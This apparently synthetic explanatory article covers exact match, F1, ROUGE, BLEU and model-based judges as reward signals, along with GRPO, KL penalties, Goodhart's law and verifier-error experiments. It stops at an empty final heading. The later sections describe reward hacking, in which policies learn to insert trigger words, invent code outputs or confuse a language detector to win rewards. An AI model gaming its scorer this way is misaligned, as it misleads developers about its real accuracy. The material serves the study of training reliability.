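# Exact match, F1 and other automatic metrics as reward signals for generative models, compared with model-based judges

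## What exact match, F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure, and how a score becomes a reward

Developers often finish training a generative language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

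The score used as a reward is nearly always a proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formally distinguishes the true reward, which developers want to maximise but cannot access, from the proxy reward, which they maximise instead. For text, the oldest proxies are fixed metrics, formulas that compare a response with a reference (an answer or other text written beforehand). The best known are exact match, token F1, ROUGE and BLEU. The alternative is a model-based judge, a second model whose output serves as the score.

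Fixed metrics need little compute and are reproducible and easy to audit, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, but they become brittle when a correct answer can be written in more than one way. A model-based judge can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently, but it also makes mistakes, and these are harder to predict than the mistakes of a metric with a known formula.

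A single question is enough to show most of this. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, and one of their sample questions asks when the first tourist travelled into space. The reference is "April 28, 2001". Suppose a policy produces four responses:

- "28 April 2001"
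- "April 28, 2011"
- "It was on 28 April 2001, when Dennis Tito flew"
- "unknown"

A person would accept the first and third and reject the other two.

### Exact match and token F1

Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the response is identical to a reference after both are normalised, and 0 otherwise. The usual definition goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, normalises text by converting it to lower case, deleting punctuation, dropping "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing extra spaces, in that order. If a question has several references, the response gets its best score against any one of them.

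Under these rules, the reference becomes "april 28 2001" and the first response becomes "28 april 2001". The strings differ, so EM is 0. The other three responses also score 0, so the metric does not distinguish a correct date in British order from no answer.

Small differences in normalisation change scores. The rules for visual question answering in VQA's *Results Format Overview* also turn number words into digits and replace most punctuation with a space, but they delete a comma between digits. Wan and colleagues report a response of "56,000" that scored zero against a reference of "56000"; the SQuAD script deletes the comma and would have given full marks. Raschka advises choosing the normalisation in advance to suit the task, rather than adjusting it after seeing a model's mistakes. None of these rules reorders a date, though. The direct remedy is to add "28 April 2001" to the list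 of references, but then somebody has to think of every other acceptable form too.

Token F1 is more forgiving. It treats the response and the reference as bags of words, ignoring order, and counts the words they share (a repeated word counts as often as it appears in both). Precision P is the shared count divided by the number of words in the response. Recall R is the shared count divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

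F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

"28 April 2001" shares all three words with the reference, so P, R and F1 are all 1. "April 28, 2011" shares two of three, so P, R and F1 are all 2/3, or 0.67. The full sentence has ten words after normalisation, and three of them are in the reference. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.3, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.3 × 1 / 1.3, or 0.46. "Unknown" scores 0. The date with the wrong year scores higher than the correct sentence because it has only one word that isn't in the reference, while the sentence has seven.

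Wan and colleagues list real outputs where this happens. One gave a composer's birthday as June 3 instead of 2 June 1943, another gave a director's as 1909 instead of 1911, and a third named an illustrator as Laurel instead of Lauren McGraw Wagner. Each of these scored 0.67. A mathematical answer that confused the even integers with the integers modulo 2 scored 1.00, since the notation for both uses the same symbols.

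None of this was a serious defect in the metrics' original use. Every answer in SQuAD is a span of text in the passage, so a system chooses where to start and stop, and it can rearrange a date only if the passage does. Most errors are in where the span starts or ends. When the dataset's creators scored one person's answers against other people's, they got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. They traced most of the mismatch to harmless extra phrases, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for "monsoon trough". F1 for that pair is 0.67, which is reasonable partial credit for an overlong span, but the answer with the wrong year gets the same score. A generative model can write anything, so it can make either error, and the score doesn't show which one it made.

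### ROUGE and BLEU

ROUGE and BLEU come from tasks with longer outputs, where nobody expects a word-for-word match. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), was after a substitute for human evaluation of summaries. Even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of the field's yearly contest, Lin noted, would take over 3,000 hours of work. ROUGE-N is the recall of n-grams:

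ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the response) / (n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length divided by the length of the reference is recall, its length divided by the length of the response is precision, and the two are combined as in F1. In Lin's formula, the weight β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The two count equally when β is 1, but the contest set β so high that only recall mattered.

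Lin's example shows how accounting for word order changes the scores. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one word pair with the reference ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-2 scores them equally, though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 but still gives the second 0.5.

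A pure recall score also doesn't penalize length. On the space question, ROUGE-1 recall is 1 for the correct sentence and 0.67 for the wrong date, which is a better ordering than F1 produces. But a response that lists a hundred dates, including the right one, also gets 1. This hardly mattered for systems that wrote summaries to a set length, but a policy under training has no such limit unless someone imposes one.

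BLEU starts instead from precision, the share of the response's n-grams that occur in a reference, for n from 1 to 4. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it in *BLEU* (2002) as a quick, inexpensive way for machine translation developers to see the effect of daily changes without waiting weeks for human ratings. Repeating a common word can inflate plain precision. For example, "the the the the the the the" has a single-word precision of 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore caps each n-gram's count at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference, which lowers this response's precision to 2/7.

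Very short outputs need another correction. The two-word output "of the" has perfect precision against one of their reference sentences. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the response length c and the closest reference length r:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions. The closest reference to "of the" has 16 words, so BP is e^(−7), less than a thousandth.

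Papineni and colleagues computed BLEU over a whole test corpus, summing the counts across sentences before dividing. Their paper warned that scores on individual sentences often depart from human judgement. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference uses "economy of East Asia", and Papineni and colleagues relied on such accidents of wording averaging out over many sentences and several translators. Even a human translator scored only 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

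A training reward has to score each response separately, so errors in individual scores don't average out before they reach the training algorithm. BLEU's formula also works poorly on short texts, because it multiplies four precisions and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a corpus of reasonable size, but it is normal for a three-word answer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses BLEU as a reward for following general instructions, applies smoothing, a small adjustment that keeps a missing long n-gram from reducing the score to zero.

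Here are the four responses under each metric, all computed on the SQuAD-normalised words, with equal weights in ROUGE-L and no smoothing in BLEU:

| Response | Correct? | EM | Token F1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2001 | yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| April 28, 2011 | no | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| It was on 28 April 2001, when Dennis Tito flew | yes | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
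| unknown | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ROUGE-2 does worst because the only response with a matching word pair ("april 28") is the wrong one. BLEU computed only up to word pairs would also favor the wrong date, scoring it 0.58 and the rest zero. Testing summary and translation metrics on a date is a little unfair, but the problem is general because each metric measures shared wording, and how much of the wording carries the meaning varies by task.

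### What a model-based judge takes as input

"Judge" covers three rather different things, and the inputs differ more than the name suggests.

Developers train a learned reward model on a large collection of human comparisons or ratings so that it gives each response a single score. Chang and colleagues note that the trained model uses only the instruction and the response, with no reference, so it can score requests with no single right answer, such as creative writing. On the space question, however, nothing in the input shows whether Tito flew in 2001 or 2011, so a correct score depends on what the model learned in training or on chance.

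An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade. In Raschka's description, it receives the original prompt, the candidate response, often a reference or supporting material, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria to check. For a summary, the criteria might be factual consistency, coverage of the source and the requested length. Raschka also notes that judges can favour longer responses, change their verdict when the candidates are reordered, and miss specialised factual errors. He recommends checking a judge against a small set of human-reviewed cases before using it at scale.

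A model-based verifier has the narrower job of deciding whether a response's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer. A rule-based verifier is a program that decides the same thing with hand-written rules, and exact match is the crudest example. The training formulas are the same whether a program or a model decides. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, defines the reward as 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

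In practice, an LLM judge can do the job of a verifier. Wan and colleagues give a prompted language model the question, the response and the reference, and ask for a yes or no. Because the judge has the reference, it needs no knowledge of the history of space tourism. It only has to match "28 April 2001" with "April 28, 2001" and distinguish 2001 from 2011. A judge that does this correctly gives the four responses 1, 0, 1 and 0.

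### Why anyone wanted to train on a metric

Exact match, ROUGE and BLEU began as ways of reporting results. They became rewards because the ordinary training method optimises something else.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) identifies two mismatches between standard training and what happens at test time. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum, over every position in the reference, of −log p(next word | the reference words before it). The first mismatch, which the paper calls exposure bias, is that the model always continues from correct text during training but from its own words at test time, so an early mistake puts it in a situation it has never seen and errors accumulate. The second is that the loss is computed word by word, but researchers then judged the finished output with BLEU or ROUGE.

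The word-level loss also mishandles the space question. The reference begins with "April", so training lowers the probability of beginning with "28", although a correct answer can start that way. A metric that scores the finished text was an improvement on this loss, and F1 scores this particular case correctly.

These metrics can't serve directly as a training loss because they provide no useful gradient. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. But a slight change to a parameter either leaves the model's choice of word the same or switches it to another word, so the F1 of the chosen text either stays constant or jumps.

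Reinforcement learning gets around this by working with the average reward instead of the reward of one text. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and r(y) for its reward. The average is

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

with the sum running over all possible responses. The rewards in this sum are fixed numbers. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and they do so smoothly. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so

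gradient of J = average over sampled responses of [ r(y) × gradient of log π(y) ]

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, follows it directly. The algorithm uses only the value that the scoring rule returns, so the rule can be a string comparison, a geometric mean of clipped counts, or a score from a language model accessed through someone else's API.

The average in the formula is over the policy's own samples, so optimizing it also addresses exposure bias. The estimate is noisy, though, because a training run can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Ranzato and colleagues worked with vocabularies of around 10,000 words and outputs of ten to thirty words, where a policy that starts out random would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding. They therefore trained on cross-entropy first, then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words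 of each output and extended it backwards in stages to the whole sequence. Reinforcement learning still normally starts from a model that can already write.

### Baselines and GRPO

F1 is never negative, so using it directly as the reward would raise the probability of every response the policy samples, some more than others. Subtracting a constant baseline b from the reward r(y) fixes this. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The signed difference r(y) − b is called the advantage. Subtracting b reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients cancel and the average of b × gradient of log π(y) is zero.

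A toy policy can illustrate the effect on these four responses. It can produce only these four, each with probability 1/4, and computes the probabilities with a softmax over one adjustable score per response. The average F1 is 0.53, and the gradient of average F1 with respect to each score is the response's probability times its advantage: 0.117 for "28 April 2001", 0.034 for the wrong date, −0.018 for the correct sentence and −0.133 for "unknown". A gradient step therefore raises the wrong date's score and lowers the correct sentence's. This follows from increasing average F1, not from sampling noise or a quirk of a particular algorithm.

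The baseline can come from a second network that learns to predict rewards, which costs memory and computing time. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, does without it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its advantage as entirely a matter of how a response compares with its peers from the same prompt. The steps are:

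1. Take a prompt and sample a group of G responses from the policy.
2. Score each one with the metric or the judge.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is that response's advantage.
4. Raise the probability of every token (word or word piece) in responses with a positive advantage, and lower it for responses with a negative one, each in proportion to the advantage.
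5. Move to other prompts, sampling from the updated policy every so often.

In step 4, a clipping rule limits how much the training objective can improve from changing any token's probability relative to the policy that produced the samples. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

With the F1 rewards 1, 0.67, 0.46 and 0, the mean is 0.532 and the standard deviation is 0.362. The table sets the resulting advantages beside those from exact match and from a correct judge:

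| Response | F1 | Advantage from F1 | EM | Advantage from EM | Judge | Advantage from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2001 | 1.00 | +1.29 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| April 28, 2011 | 0.67 | +0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| It was on 28 April 2001, when Dennis Tito flew | 0.46 | −0.19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| unknown | 0 | −1.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Wan and colleagues divide by the group size minus one, which shrinks the F1 advantages to 1.12, 0.32, −0.17 and −1.27 without changing their signs.

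So F1 trains the policy towards a wrong date and away from a correct sentence. The wrong date is a false positive (a bad response that is rewarded), and the correct sentence is a false negative (a good response that goes unrewarded). Every token shares the advantage of its response, so training reinforces "2011" as well as "April", and discourages the correct year in the third response along with "Dennis Tito". The policy also learns to answer in three words, a style the developer may want but did not deliberately choose.

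The sign of a response's advantage depends on the other responses it is compared with. If the policy had produced a second "unknown" instead of "28 April 2001", the correct sentence would have had an advantage of +0.62 and training would have reinforced it, though the wrong date would have had a larger advantage of +1.32.

Exact match gives all four responses the same reward, so all four advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. (The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.) A harsh metric often wastes a prompt instead of training the policy on a false signal, which is arguably the less harmful failure. But if someone adds "28 April 2001" to the references, the first response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so training penalizes the correct sentence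 as much as "unknown".

Uniform groups also occur with a perfect judge, when a question is so easy or hard that every response gets the same verdict. To avoid them, Wan and colleagues sampled 256 attempts at each question before part of their training, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly at least once but in no more than half of its attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because their rewards have a small standard deviation. In a group of eight responses with a yes-or-no reward, each success gets an advantage of +1 if four succeed, but a lone success gets +2.65. The larger advantage is useful when the lone success is a correct answer to a hard question, but a wrong answer that the scorer marks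 as correct gets the same advantage. Because real successes are scarce on hard questions, even occasional scorer errors can account for a good part of what the policy learns from them.

### The KL penalty and best-of-N

GRPO as DeepSeek presented it has one more term, the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy far from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π₀ is the starting policy. Training then maximises

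average reward − β × KL divergence

and β sets the price of moving. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the purpose as preventing reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the proxy while the intended quality does not improve. The idea is that a proxy is most trustworthy on text like the text the model already writes.

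Not everyone keeps the term. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations set β to zero, and Wan and colleagues leave the penalty out too. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a checker compares the answer with a known one.)

The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't affect the direction. For a given β, the policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With F1 as the reward, the odds of the wrong date against the correct sentence rise by a factor of 7.8 at β = 0.1 and 1.23 at β = 1. A stronger penalty reduces this damage, but it also reduces the benefit from comparisons where F1 scores the better response higher.

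A developer can also optimise against a score without training on it. In best-of-N, the model writes N responses, the metric or judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) lists this kind of selection, which it calls rejection sampling, as one of two popular ways to optimise against a learned reward model, along with reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Raising N has a similar effect to weakening that penalty by lowering β, because the search for whatever the score favours becomes harder.

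On the space question, best-of-four under F1 returns "28 April 2001", which is correct. Without that response, best-of-three under F1 returns the wrong date, while a correct judge returns the sentence about Tito. Exact match produces a tie in both cases. F1 and exact match can make this selection only when a reference answer is available, as it is for training questions. A user who asks when the first tourist flew doesn't supply a reference, so only a scorer that works without one, such as a learned reward model, can choose among the candidates.

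## Theory: why raising a proxy score can lower the quality it stands for

Training on F1 would have made a wrong date more common on the space question, an example of a general problem that economists and social scientists described in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in the data tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, cites Campbell's 1979 paper and credits him with noting the problem first, independently of Goodhart.

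The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attributes this reformulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It doesn't include a reason for the failure, which can happen in several ways.

### Four ways for a text metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

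Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If a score equals true quality plus a random error, selecting for a high score selects for both quality and good luck. The translation with the highest BLEU score out of 100 is probably better than average, but it probably also happens to match the reference translator's choice of words. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs then scores about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its quality is only about 1.8 above, compared with 2.5 if the selection were based on quality itself. Selecting on the score still improves quality, but by less than the gain in score.

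That mild result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. Exact match, F1, ROUGE and BLEU all lie between 0 and 1, which limits the size of their errors, while a learned reward model's score is usually unbounded.

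Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score leads to outputs unlike those on which score and quality were correlated. Among summaries of ordinary length, higher ROUGE recall usually means that the summary covers more of the content. A policy with no length limit can copy the entire source document, which brings recall close to 1 without summarizing anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and describes the extremal case as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

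In causal Goodhart, the score and quality share a cause, and training changes the score without changing that cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimising against that model produces answers that are longer but no better. BLEU has the same weakness. Good translations share four-word sequences with the reference because they express the same meaning, but a policy can learn to produce common four-word sequences without expressing that meaning.

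Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A team entering a summarisation contest scored only on ROUGE recall has a similar incentive to pad every summary to the length limit. A policy in training can produce the same result without any aims, since the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score.

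### Why agreement on ordinary outputs is weak evidence

Developers usually check a metric or a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings on a sample of outputs. Optimising for those scores then favours kinds of output that the sample may not contain.

An invented case shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose a policy's responses range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and a judge scores each one at exactly its true quality, with one exception. One response in 10,000 contains a phrase that the judge overrates, so it scores 1.1 although it is worthless. Over all the policy's responses, the correlation between score and quality is 0.999. A check on 500 random responses has a 95% chance of not including the exception at all. Now let a developer apply best-of-N with this judge:

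| N | Chance of keeping a worthless response | Average quality of the response kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.05 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, but quality peaks at around N = 100 and then collapses. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in quality in controlled experiments on learned reward models.

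### Hackable proxies

A developer might hope to find a metric that can't fail this way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is nearly impossible under a strict definition of failure. Write P(π) for a policy's average proxy reward and T(π) for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

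P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers true quality. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that, roughly, contains some policy and every small adjustment to its probabilities. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones.

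Raising a metric's average score can lower average quality even when the metric ranks every response correctly. Suppose three responses have true quality 0, 1 and 2, and the metric scores them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always writes the middle response has average quality 1 and average score 1. A policy that writes the worst response 60% of the time and the best 40% of the time has average quality 0.8 and average score 1.2. Both averages are linear in the response probabilities, so to rule out such reversals on a single prompt, the metric must equal true quality up to a change of scale and starting point.

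For a finite set of policies, however, such as those that always give the same response to the same prompt, Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist. In their example, a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. This suggests that a developer can leave minor criteria out of a rubric for grading text as long as their combined weight doesn't exceed that of any single remaining criterion.

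The theorem removes a guarantee, but it doesn't predict what a training run will do. A proxy counts as hackable if even one bad pair of policies exists, and training may never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and call their definition arguably too strict. The definition also counts policies that behave excellently but have a low proxy score, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. They consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable too.

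### Correlated proxies and the limits of a KL penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict definition, which requires only that the proxy correlates with true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. This reflects how people choose proxies in practice. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a score that tracks the goal there. In one of the paper's simulations, average vehicle speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's level.

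With this definition they prove that a policy can improve true reward if it maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty has to be. Their theory favours a different penalty from the usual KL divergence, though. For a single response to a prompt, it is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

where π₀ is the base policy. A short calculation shows where it comes from. Measure score and quality in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The part of quality that the score doesn't explain has standard deviation √(1 − r²), and moving the policy can turn that part against the developer by at most √χ² times as much:

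gain in quality ≥ r × gain in score − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

In the invented case above, a policy that always writes the overrated phrase gains 2.1 standard deviations of score. Its χ² is 9,999, so even with r = 0.999 the second term is about 3.8, and the bound permits a loss of 1.7, which is also the actual loss. The KL divergence is only 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000. If the phrase were ten times rarer, the KL divergence would rise by 2.3, while χ² would rise tenfold. A KL penalty therefore stays relatively small when a policy concentrates on something the original model almost never wrote. In experiments in four settings, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of strength than KL penalties and often gave higher true reward.

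### Error rates when a reward is right or wrong

Exact match, verifiers and yes-or-no judges give a reward of 1 or 0, so two numbers describe their errors. Let p be the share of wrong responses that the scorer rewards, and n the share of correct ones that it refuses. Assume for now that neither depends on anything else about the response. A correct response then earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns p. The difference is

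J = 1 − p − n

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a coin flip. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain, subtracting the group's average reward cancels the constant p and leaves a learning signal scaled by J.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the scorer rewards 10% of wrong responses (p = 0.1) and rejects 30% of correct ones (n = 0.3), so J = 0.6. The scorer then rewards 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28% of responses. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is 0.7 − 0.28 = 0.42 for a correct response and 0.1 − 0.28 = −0.18 for a wrong one. A perfect scorer would give 0.70 and −0.30. The noisy values are exactly 0.6 times these, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but each step achieves less. GRPO's division by the standard deviation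 changes the factor to 0.61.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what follows for a whole GRPO run. If J is positive, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero, and at J = 0.5 this takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect scorer. At J = 0 the policy drifts without direction. If J is negative, training drives it towards wrong answers. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs, randomly flipping the verdicts of the tests at chosen rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps the results, averaged over five runs, were:

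| J | False-positive rate p | False-negative rate n | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results follow the predicted order, and the model still learns something from a scorer that rejects 70% of correct programs. False positives harm training more than false negatives at the same J. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is smaller for the scorer with only false negatives because it gives few rewards on problems this hard.

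Rad and colleagues predict that noisy runs eventually catch up, but the experiment was too short to show it. The prediction also assumes there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. A lower J moves that point towards the original model, so extra training doesn't recover the loss.

### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

The analysis so far treats p and n as constants, but p can rise during training. Suppose a scorer accepts any response containing a certain word, and 5% of wrong responses contain it at first. J starts high, at 0.95. Because every response with the word earns the reward, training makes the word more common, and p rises. Once every response contains the word, all rewards are equal and the model can learn nothing more from them.

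Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it is independent of the question and the response once correctness is fixed, and systematic if it depends on them. They compared the two by adding errors to a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, and the policies were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, two open models. Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The scores below are the percentages of new questions answered correctly in a single attempt:

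| Errors added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Refuses a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
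| Rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did modest damage even at a rate of 50%. Systematic false negatives did little damage, because the policy learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

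The two keywords had such different effects because the models learned a different habit with each. To earn the reward for "Certainly", they began with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Their performance stalled because the reward no longer depended on the answer. For "python", they learned to write code followed by an invented output, so the reward reinforced a way of answering that produces wrong numbers.

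Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect checker would give to responses containing the trigger. When they repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Rewarding "reason step by", for example, produced a model that repeated the prompt and almost never answered. Rare phrases with a negative value usually disappeared before doing harm, and rewarding "let me verify" left accuracy at 89%. Phrases with a positive value led to a plateau.

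A low error rate at the start therefore did not protect the models. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it were worse, especially OLMo. The harm also depends on what the policy already tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that wrongly rewarded that word did not harm it. When the checker rewarded the word only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it.

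### Rising reward, falling correctness

Injected errors allow researchers to watch true accuracy throughout training, which developers often can't do. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a rising reward conceals a decline. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let a be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then a(1 − h). If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while h rises from 10% to 50%, average reward goes up by 30 points and correctness falls from 45% to 40%. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

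a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a)

Two effects change h. The first is feedback, because accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted responses, and training pushes harder towards them as that share grows. The second depends on how the model generalises from an update. An update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct responses, or it may favour correct responses over accepted errors and outweigh the feedback.

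Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, even if it includes every response, reward and gradient. The record would have been identical if all the accepted responses had been correct, because the verifier would have given the same rewards. Detecting accepted errors requires another source of information about correctness, such as a person checking a sample.

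Whether an accepted error spreads depends partly on how many prompts it is accepted for. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. The verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each question, so its false-positive rate stayed constant while they varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 12.8% of rewarded responses were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each question had its own wrong answer, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, 16.0% of rewarded responses were wrong and true accuracy was 84.0%.

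The effect arises because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes the model more likely to give it on all of them, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own parameters, the effect disappeared. They also calculated that a policy at the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, unlike one produced by real training, would not show the effect, because the reward multiplies the probabilities of all accepted responses to a question by the same factor and so leaves their relative proportions unchanged.

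The size of the effect varied widely. In the ten runs where all questions shared the wrong answer, that answer's final share ranged from 2% to 56%, so the average rise over the starting level is within the margin of error. At a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The difference between widely shared and isolated errors was more robust and held at every learning rate where training was stable.

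Errors in real checkers can also be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined false positives already present in a published set of programming tests, instead of adding its own. Gupta and Joshi report that these raised training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20.

### What this implies for exact match, F1 and judges

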